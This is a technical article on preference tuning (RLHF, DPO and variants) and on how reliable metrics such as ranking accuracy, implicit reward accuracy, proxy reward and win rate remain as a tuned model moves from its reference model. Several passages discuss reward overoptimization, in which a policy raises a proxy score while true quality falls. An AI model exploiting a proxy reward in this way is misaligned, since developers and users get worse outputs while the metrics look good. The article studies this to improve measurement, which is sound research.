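# How Reliable Preference-Tuning Metrics Are as a Model Moves Away from Its Reference Model

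## Preference tuning and the numbers used to judge it

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model to write responses people prefer. By then the model has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers to instructions. Imitation does not teach the model which of two answers is better, so preference tuning adds that information. A person, or now very often another language model, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward responses like the preferred one.

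There are two main methods of preference tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between outputs to train a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to earn high scores. An early example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from human comparisons of outputs from its developers' own models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style training on machine-labelled comparisons.

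Developers monitor either kind of training with a few proxy metrics because carefully reading thousands of responses is slow. Most of these metrics come directly from the training formulas, so this section explains the formulas first.

### From comparisons to a reward

Each data point in preference tuning is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w, and a dispreferred response y_l. Lambert points out that both responses may be correct, or both wrong, and the label records only which one was preferred.

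To get from such choices to a score, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because the worse response is sometimes preferred, the model allows for disagreement and careless labels. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

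In RLHF a reward model learns to estimate r. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Its training loss on one preference pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over the dataset. The loss is large when the reward model scores the dispreferred response higher and shrinks toward zero as the preferred response pulls ahead.

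### The reference model and KL divergence

The second step of RLHF trains the language model, or policy, to write responses that score well. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. A fixed copy of it stays on hand for comparison while the tuned model, π, changes. The objective, averaged over prompts, is to maximize

(average reward of the responses π writes) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

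The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β, a positive number which the developer picks, sets its price. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), over responses y written by π.

Developers can't sum over all possible responses, so they sample some from the tuned model, compute each one's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. At 10 nats, a response from the tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference model, on geometric average.

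KL divergence from the reference model is asymmetric. It weights each response by how often the tuned model writes it, so it increases a lot when the tuned model produces text that the reference model hardly ever would, but only a little when the tuned model stops producing text that the reference model does. If a tuned model dropped half of the reference model's probability mass and kept the rest in proportion, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats.

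KL divergence also applies when the model has not been retrained. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, which produces a new distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its KL divergence from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they warn against using KL to compare different methods. Some changes to a model raise the KL without affecting reward, while a well-targeted change can alter behaviour considerably and add little KL. KL is much more informative for comparisons within a single method.

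Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the tuned model close to its reference model. First, the reward model is accurate on the kind of responses it was trained on, so a policy that moves away from them is scored on text where no one has checked the reward model's accuracy. Second, the penalty for moving away preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. According to Lambert, when this control fails, the model may repeat text, suddenly switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

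Some researchers replace the penalty with a hard limit, maximizing reward while keeping the KL divergence below K, a fixed budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes such a limit as the consensus recipe for preventing overoptimization, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls. The penalty and the budget both control the tradeoff between reward and divergence, and a higher β corresponds to a smaller K.

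### The optimum that RLHF and DPO share

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. With a normalizing constant added and subtracted, that expression becomes the KL divergence between π and a certain new distribution, minus a term that training cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible policy is that new distribution:

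π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Perfect RLHF therefore reweights the reference model's responses. It cannot produce a response to which the reference model gave zero probability, and a response that was very improbable under the reference model needs a large reward to become likely.

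The size of the shift away from the reference model depends on β. Suppose two responses have rewards that differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimal tuned model multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-reward response by e, or about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000. With a high β, the tuned model behaves mostly like the reference model. As β falls, it follows the reward more closely, including any mistakes in the reward.

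Computing π_opt directly is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices written entirely in terms of two language models. DPO puts the model under training in the place of π_opt and fits it to the preference pairs with the same kind of loss that trains a reward model:

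−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is positive if the response is more probable under the tuned model than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response y_w up and that of the dispreferred response y_l down, with larger updates for pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the implicit reward of y_l falls further.

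Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, but they train on different data. RLHF repeatedly samples new responses from the current model and scores them, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs and never samples from the model. DPO's β influences how far the model moves from the reference model, but the loss does not measure the KL divergence from the reference on responses the model generates.

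### One pair, two verdicts

Two of the stand-in numbers use only preference pairs and the probabilities that language models assign to them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which π(y_w | x) is at least as large as π(y_l | x). Implicit reward accuracy is the share in which y_w has the higher implicit reward. A model can get the same pair right by one measure and wrong by the other.

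Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the dispreferred one −44, and tuning changes these to −48 and −45.

| Response | Reference model | Tuned model | Change | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −50 | −48 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Dispreferred | −44 | −45 | −1 | −0.1 |

Tuning has raised the preferred response's log-probability and lowered the dispreferred one's. The preferred response now has the higher implicit reward, by 0.3, so the DPO loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training. But the tuned model still gives the dispreferred response a log-probability 3 nats higher, which makes it about 20 times as probable as the preferred one. The pair therefore counts as correct under implicit reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy.

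This happens because the reference model favoured the dispreferred response by 6 nats, a factor of about 400 in probability, and tuning has closed only half of that gap. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the wrong response by c nats, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on it is no higher than −log σ(βc). With c = 6 and β = 0.1, that threshold is about 0.44. A loss of 0.55 would have guaranteed the right order if the reference model had ranked the pair correctly from the start. A developer therefore cannot tell from the loss curve alone whether the tuned model ranks the pair correctly.

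The shared optimum does not always rank the preferred response first either. If the reference model gives the dispreferred response a log-probability 6 nats higher, the optimum at β = 0.1 reverses that order only if the reward gap exceeds 0.6. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means that more than about 65% of raters favour the preferred response. If raters are more divided, a perfectly trained model would still rank the dispreferred response first.

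Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical than implicit reward accuracy because users receive text sampled from the tuned model, not from the ratio between two models. That seems right, but they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and it is also affected by response length. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that the model processes), so longer responses tend to get lower values, and preferred responses are often the longer ones. Dividing by length corrects for this, but no one quite knows how to sample from the resulting quantity. Implicit reward accuracy largely avoids the length problem because the implicit reward compares the tuned model's probability with the reference model's probability for the same text. However, it carries no information at the start of training, when the two models are identical and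 every implicit reward is zero.

The loss and ranking accuracy both take little compute to measure, because the responses are already written and labelled. The tuned model only has to process each response once, and the reference model's values can be saved and reused. In practice, tuned models often have surprisingly low ranking accuracy, even after the loss has fallen.

### Numbers that need a scorer or a judge

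Reward-model accuracy is the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, so it measures the reward model rather than the language model. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt, so guessing gives 50%. It can also test DPO-tuned models, using their implicit reward as the score. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), is harder. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, and each case outside one subset for ties has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. Several language models wrote the responses. Testing a reward model on an existing benchmark of this kind takes one scoring pass.

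A reward model's accuracy, however, may change with the response pairs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as how often the reward model and the true reward agree on which response is better, for pairs drawn from a chosen distribution. Benchmarks use off-policy pairs, meaning responses that came from somewhere other than the model being trained. During RLHF, the reward model scores only on-policy responses, which the current policy has just written.

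The average score on those on-policy responses is the proxy reward, which RLHF trains the model to increase. Recording it takes almost no extra work because training already computes it. Its absolute level means little because the scale has no natural zero, so researchers who compare several reward models have to align the scales first. Gao and colleagues shifted each scale so that the starting policy averaged zero. The reward is called a proxy because it is an estimate learned from limited data, and training pushes the model toward whatever raises that estimate.

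Researchers need a measure of the true reward to tell how far a proxy departs from it, and human labels are an expensive way to get one. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract for human preference data. Differences between policies are often slight, so detecting them takes many labels, and tracing a curve means repeating the measurement at many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. In their experiments, a gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then trained the policy against a proxy while separately scoring its responses with the gold model. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters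 and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on up to 300,000 comparisons.

Gold reward is thus an on-policy metric that requires one pass of a large model per response. The experiments treat it as the true reward by definition. They can show how a weaker scorer fails to track a stronger one, but they can't reveal a flaw in the gold model itself, because they include no better scorer to check it against.

Win rate comes closest to measuring what developers want to know. It is how often a judge prefers the tuned model's response to a comparison model's response, or to a fixed reference answer, for the same prompt. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that no other measure is properly grounded in preference data, because the others leave out either what judges prefer or how often the model would write each response. Ranking accuracy leaves out the second, since it uses fixed pairs of responses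 that the model may be unlikely to produce.

A win rate depends on the opponent and the set of prompts. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a DPO-tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time. Its summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on, beat those supplied with the dataset 36% of the time.

Win rate also takes the most work to measure well of the on-policy numbers. The model must generate fresh responses for every checkpoint (saved version of the model), and someone must judge them. Human judgement is the usual standard but is slow, so most researchers now use a strong language model as the judge. The Reddit comparison used GPT-4, which agreed with human raters 67% of the time in a check on 272 human responses, while the humans agreed with each other 65% of the time. That is respectable, although the disagreement among humans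 limits how closely any judge can match them. Win rate has a further role with DPO, which has no separate reward model and so no proxy reward in the usual sense. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward when they studied how DPO-tuned models deteriorate.

Early in tuning, there is some reason to trust all of these numbers. In the standard recipe, the preference pairs are sampled from the reference model, the reward model is trained on those same samples, and the policy still produces similar text. As the policy moves away from the reference model, ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy are still measured on the old responses in the fixed pairs, while the proxy reward comes from a reward model scoring text less and less like its training data. Even a win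 rate depends on a judge who may not have seen such responses before. Does a rise in one of these numbers still mean a better model after this shift, and if so, how far can the policy move before it no longer does?

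## Why tuned models still rank many preference pairs wrongly

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of fourteen open models released between 2019 and early 2024. Ten were reference models, from GPT-2 up to Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Four were preference-tuned: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each of six public preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, for example, crowdworkers chose between two replies from an AI assistant, while Stanford Human Preferences compares Reddit comments by their upvotes.

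On most of these datasets, the tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, while guessing would give 50%. On the HH-RLHF test set, all fourteen models scored between 45% and 47%. Zephyr scored 46.2% before DPO and 46.5% after it, and GPT-2, by far the weakest of the group at generating text, scored 46.0%. Many developers had not documented their training data, so it is unclear which models had already been trained on which pairs. Still, the tuned models did no better on this test set than models with no preference tuning.

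The exception was Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a dataset of machine-written responses, on which the models ranked 66% to 80% of pairs correctly. Scores on UltraFeedback were below 2%, but they aren't comparable with the rest because UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and the researchers counted an example as correct only if the model put all four in the right order. Guessing would do that about 4% of the time.

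### Longer responses start at a disadvantage

The length effect mentioned earlier explains much of why models score below chance. Suppose a model assigns two responses the same average log-probability, −1 nat per token. If one has 100 tokens and the other 80, the shorter one's total log-probability is 20 nats higher, which makes it almost 500 million times as probable. Since people often prefer the longer response, raw ranking accuracy can easily fall below 50%. On the Stanford Human Preferences test set, every model scored between 23% and 25%, whatever its size or training. Always picking the shorter response would probably have scored about the same.

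The most extreme pair that Chen and colleagues show comes from a conversation about VPN services, which the user ends by saying they will look up reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model, Pythia 2.8B, assigned the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than the long one.

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this handicap. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* when they added a penalty to DPO. In Chen and colleagues' data, this adjustment raises the models' ranking accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Their results below compare the four tuned models with the score that perfect training would reach on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes on each pair.

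| Tuned model | Raw accuracy | Raw, perfect training | Length-normalized accuracy | Length-normalized, perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

### How accurate perfect training would be

The perfect-training columns follow from the optimal policy that RLHF and DPO share, which reweights the reference model's responses by their rewards. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals log(α / (1 − α)), where α is the share of raters who choose the preferred response. If the reference model favours the dispreferred response by c nats, then

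log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x)) = (1/β) · log(α / (1 − α)) − c.

The first term is the correction that the raters' agreement supports, and the second is the reference model's error. The optimal model ranks the pair correctly if the correction is larger than the error.

Suppose the reference model favors the dispreferred response by 6 nats and β = 0.1. If 70% of raters agree on the preference, log(0.7 / 0.3) is about 0.85, and dividing by β gives a correction of 8.5 nats. The preferred response ends up ahead by about 2.5 nats, which makes it 12 times as probable. If only 60% agree, the correction is 4.1 nats, and the dispreferred response is still ahead by about 1.9 nats, or 7 times as probable, even though training has fully optimized the objective. Some wrong rankings are therefore an intended result of keeping the tuned model close to the reference model.

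Chen and colleagues call the average result of this test over a dataset the idealized ranking accuracy. They did not know the β used for every model, so they computed the accuracy for five values between 0.01 and 10, and the table shows the median. The four models fall short of this median by 19 to 59 percentage points. The gap is smallest for Gemma with length normalization and largest for Llama 2 without it.

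I̶t̶ is worth being careful with the size of that gap.

AlpacaFarm has four votes per pair, and the calculation treats a unanimous vote as roughly 99.9% agreement. Four votes can't establish agreement that high. If 80% of people preferred a response, four raters would still all choose it about 41% of the time. The raw ceilings are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even 99.9% agreement can only make up for a reference error of about 0.7 nats. Yet Zephyr's lowest ceiling across the five values of β is 90%, while the model it started from ranked only about 42% of these pairs correctly. Nearly half of all pairs would therefore need reference errors below 0.7 nats, which is implausible for whole responses. These problems affect the gap between the ceilings and the measured accuracies, but not the measured accuracies themselves.

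The calculation also assumes that human choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, but they may not. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ordering satisfies all three majorities, so every model must get at least one of the pairs wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity, but not the error from preferences like these.

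### How far the loss has to fall

Perfect training is a long way from what developers actually run, so it helps to know how much training a single pair needs. Let m be the preferred response's lead in log-probability under the tuned model, which is negative while the model ranks the pair wrongly. The DPO loss on the pair is then

−log σ(β(m + c)).

The ranking is correct once m reaches zero, where the loss is −log σ(βc). The loss always falls as m grows, so any lower loss also means a correct ranking. This proves the threshold that Chen and colleagues derive.

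In the earlier two-response example, where c = 6 and tuning has brought m to −3, training must raise m by another 3 nats to lower the loss from 0.55 to the threshold of 0.44. The threshold falls quickly as the reference error grows. The quantity σ(βc) is also the level of rater agreement above which the optimal policy corrects the pair, so one table can show both this level and the loss threshold.

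| Reference error c, in nats | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Rater agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.44 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 99.995% |

A loss of 0.0067 means the model predicts the human label with 99.3% confidence. Human labels are rarely that predictable, so a model that reaches such a loss on many pairs has probably memorized them. An error of 50 nats is not unusual when two responses differ in length by a few dozen tokens.

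A smaller β raises the loss threshold without making the pair any easier to correct. At β = 0.01, the threshold for a 6-nat error is 0.66, barely below the starting loss, but the two log-probabilities still have to shift by 6 nats relative to each other.

Changing the loss function does not necessarily help either. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the model toward a fixed gain of 1/(2τ) nats over the reference model, where the developer chooses τ. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly by 6 nats, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks it wrongly by 1 nat.

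### Few rankings change during training

Chen and colleagues then tracked the rankings while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs and Llama 2 for one. At intervals, the researchers sorted 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current model did.

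It makes sense to stop such a run when the loss on held-out data is lowest, because the model starts to overfit after that. For most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, this was at the end of the first pass. By then, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The average loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because the model had widened its margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after training continued far beyond the stopping point.

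These were training pairs, so poor generalization can't explain the result. The result also explains the finished models' unimpressive scores. If a reference model ranks 46% of pairs correctly, correcting a tenth of the others adds about 5 points, and the model loses some of that gain when it starts to misrank pairs it used to rank correctly. One limitation is that all nine runs used the same dataset.

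On the hardest pairs, training increased the loss. Every pair starts at 0.69, but the loss on the VPN pair, averaged over the three Pythia runs, was 3.05 at the stopping point. On average, then, training had moved the odds further towards the rejected reply, "You're welcome." This may not be a failure. Plenty of people would be happy with the short reply, and Chen and colleagues note that pairs that are easy to learn tend to have clearer labels.

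### Weak updates where the reference model is wrong

DPO weights each pair's influence on an update by σ(−β(m + c)). This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the tuned model improves on the reference model, even if the tuned model's ranking is still wrong. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1 and the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 3 nats. Once training has cut that lead to 1 nat, the weight is only 0.12, although the dispreferred response is still 2.7 times as probable.

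Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B already tuned with SimPO, a preference-tuning method that uses no reference model, on the UltraFeedback training set. Even this model ranked the dispreferred response higher in about 45% of pairs. A better reference model therefore reduces the problem, but much of it remains.

Their remedy, HyPO, changes one line of the DPO code. Training is the same as in DPO for pairs the reference model ranks correctly. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, HyPO sets the reference model's error c to zero, as if it had rated both responses equally likely. The loss on that pair is then −log σ(βm), which drops below 0.69 exactly when the ranking becomes correct, however large the original error was.

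Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of this change by training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with each method, from the same starting model and with the same settings. On held-out pairs, DPO reached a ranking accuracy of 55.9% and HyPO reached 60.4%, which still leaves about two in five pairs in the wrong order. DPO with an added imitation loss on the preferred responses reached only 56.3%. The judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

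Response length may explain some of HyPO's advantage over DPO. The comparison used β = 0.01, at which the two methods weight pairs with small errors almost equally. If training has cut a 6-nat error to 3, the pair's weight is 0.51 under HyPO and 0.49 under DPO. If it has cut a 100-nat error to 50, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. HyPO uses raw probabilities, so many of the largest errors are presumably in pairs whose preferred response is much longer, and HyPO raises the weight of those pairs most. HyPO's win rate against a GPT-4 model from 2023 was 6.6 points higher than DPO's, but only 4.5 points higher after a statistical correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

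The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a stronger reference model and an extra margin. In the Llama 3 experiments that remove these additions, the one-line change accounts for about half of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the wrong ranking.

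Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, reach a similar diagnosis and also identify the opposite problem. If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly by 6 nats, DPO still starts with a weight of 0.5 on that pair and widens a margin that is already sufficient. HyPO does not address this problem. AMaPO sets a separate target for each pair, with a large margin for wrongly ranked pairs and none for correctly ranked ones.

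Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, drew the opposite lesson from Chen and colleagues' results. They reasoned that if DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly, training should give those pairs less weight. This change raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO. When they gave the wrong pairs more weight instead, the model did worse than with DPO.

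The two findings conflict less than they seem to. FocalPO counts a pair as wrong when the preferred response has the lower implicit reward, whereas HyPO looks at which response the reference model assigns higher probability. If tuning cuts the error on a pair from 6 nats to 3, the pair is right by FocalPO's test but still wrong by HyPO's. However, FocalPO's success suggests that tuning can improve a model's responses without specifically targeting its worst rankings.

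### What a low score leaves open

Low ranking accuracy does not show that DPO has failed to meet its training objective. The DPO loss rewards a change in relative probability. Wills and colleagues show that implicit reward accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so a loss within 0.005 of the minimum guarantees an implicit reward accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best achievable. There is no such guarantee for ranking accuracy. They add that even high implicit reward accuracy does not establish that the model writes better responses.

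A single token in the preferred response can be enough to make a model rank a pair wrongly. Im and colleagues looked at how DPO changed the probability of individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most changes were within 2.5 nats either way, but the largest drop in a response was typically around 10 nats, which is enough to overturn a 6-nat lead. They think this concentration of large drops in a few tokens explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses in the dataset less probable.

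Ranking accuracy can also mislead when used to compare models. On the synthetic dataset, with length normalization, the base version of Gemma 7B ranked 93.1% of pairs correctly and the instruction-tuned version only 56.6%, but few people would choose the base model as an assistant because of this. Chen and colleagues find that ranking accuracy rises with win rate early in tuning, but they also point out that training could make a language model excellent at classifying preference data but poor at writing text.

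## How the link between ranking accuracy and win rate changes with distance

Ranking accuracy is much easier to measure than win rate, so developers would save a lot of work if they could use it instead. Chen and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model from 2023, and found that the two metrics rise together while the model is near its reference model. As tuning moves the model farther away, ranking accuracy keeps rising but win rate falls.

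### One model followed through DPO

Chen and colleagues trained the model with DPO on HH-RLHF, using the same settings as when they tracked its rankings. At each checkpoint, they measured ranking accuracy, as well as win rate on 500 responses to prompts from the training set. GPT-4, set up as the AlpacaEval benchmark's automatic judge, compared these responses with the reference model's. The tuned model starts out identical to the reference model, so its win rate should begin near 50%.

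Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training. Later, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising modestly. The loss on test data was still falling at that point, whereas in ordinary overfitting it would have risen.

The measurements end at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so a developer who followed the usual stopping rule would have kept a model that the judge rated lower than an earlier one. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the reward margin too far damages writing ability that the model gained in pretraining.

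With 500 responses, sampling error alone gives each win rate a 95% margin of about ±4.4 points. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint narrows the margin for differences between checkpoints, but a dip of two or three points from one checkpoint to the next would still mean little. The evidence is in the overall shape of the curve, which comes from only one model.

The decline could also arise simply because crowdworkers labelled the training pairs while GPT-4 judged the responses. If their preferences differ, a model could keep improving by the crowdworkers' standard while getting worse by GPT-4's.

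### Nine models with different weights on the reference model

Chen and colleagues also changed the training objective itself. They multiplied the reference model's part of the DPO loss by a factor γ, so that the loss on one pair became

−log σ(β(m + γc)).

As before, m is the preferred response's lead under the tuned model and c is the reference model's error. γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and γ = 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B for up to five epochs at each of nine values of γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and compared the best model from each run.

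The factor γ controls how hard it is to correct a wrong ranking. The table shows this effect for a pair with a 6-nat reference error, 70% agreement among raters and β = 0.1. The last column gives the pair's weight in the first training update.

| γ | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct | Preferred response's lead after perfect training | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 8.5 nats | 0.65 |
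| 1 | 0.44 | 2.5 nats | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −3.5 nats | 0.35 |

When γ was 1.25 or higher, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction from one model to the next. Ordinary DPO uses γ = 1, just below that range. Across the nine models, much as across the checkpoints of the single DPO run, the two metrics rose together near the reference model and diverged farther from it.

This is useful support, although γ changes more than distance. The optimal policy under the new loss is proportional to π_ref^γ · exp(r/β). At γ = 2, this policy squares the reference model's probabilities before accounting for reward. If the reference model favored one of two equally good responses 60% to 40%, the optimal policy would favor it 69% to 31%. The starting weights also show that a large γ shifts training away from pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. These effects may explain some of the differences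 among the nine models.

### Distance between weights and distance between distributions

In both experiments, "distance" means how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values. Deng and colleagues cite the result as showing that ranking accuracy predicts performance "within a certain KL divergence range", but Chen and colleagues did not plot the result against KL divergence.

Weight distance and KL divergence can differ a lot, because a model's outputs are far more sensitive to some changes in its weights than to others. For a small change δ in the weights,

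KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each combination of weights affects the model's output probabilities. Imagine a model with only two weights, whose entries on the diagonal of F are 100 and 0.01, with zeros elsewhere. Changing the sensitive weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Changing the other weight by the same amount produces 0.00005 nats, although the weight distance is identical. In an extreme case, someone could swap two units in a hidden layer together with all their connections. The weights would move, and the KL divergence would stay at exactly zero.

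KL divergence also depends on response length, because it adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens but only 1 nat over 20. The same change in weights can therefore produce a much larger KL divergence on prompts that call for essays than on prompts that call for a single line.

Within one training run, ranking accuracy and win rate would probably still rise together and then separate if the horizontal axis showed KL divergence. Later checkpoints are usually farther from the start by either measure, and Rafailov and colleagues saw KL divergence grow almost steadily during their own DPO runs in 2024. But the KL divergence at which accuracy and win rate separate is unknown, so a developer can't use it to set a limit on training. The pattern is less certain across the nine γ models, which had different objectives and may have moved in different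 directions, so ordering them by KL divergence could give a different sequence.

### Little relation across many runs

Rafailov and colleagues looked for a similar link in a much larger set of models and mostly didn't find one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a variant of DPO whose loss drops to zero once the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected response's by 1. They tried seven values of β for each method and size, for a total of 63 configurations. A version of GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

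Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation across the three model sizes, but no discernible relation within any one size. The overall trend arose because larger models both fit the preference data better and wrote better summaries.

The training loss was no more informative, whereas in pretraining and instruction tuning a lower loss does tend to mean a better model. *Preference learning made easy* gives a small numerical example with two tuned models that choose among three possible responses. The model with the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64) has the lower win rate (69% against 70%) and is also farther from the reference model in KL divergence. The one-point difference in win rate is tiny, but the example uses exact probabilities, so it can't be due to sampling or judging errors.

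In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the same question within single training runs. They trained 770-million-parameter models with the IPO loss on four preference datasets. Offline models learned from a fixed set of response pairs, while online models learned from pairs they had just generated, which a separate preference model labelled during training.

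The offline models' implicit reward accuracy on the fixed pairs rose from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online models' accuracy stayed just below 50%, even though they generally wrote better responses. Even among the offline checkpoints alone, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

In this experiment, Tang and colleagues used the same 11-billion-parameter preference model to label the fixed pairs and to judge the win rates. Better accuracy still didn't bring a better win rate, even though both measures were based on the same preferences. Differences in taste between crowdworkers and GPT-4 may have contributed to the decline that Chen and colleagues saw, but accuracy and win rate can diverge without such differences.

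### Whether the findings conflict

Chen and colleagues report a strong link between ranking accuracy and win rate near the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues report almost no link to win rate, but they measured implicit reward accuracy instead of ranking accuracy.

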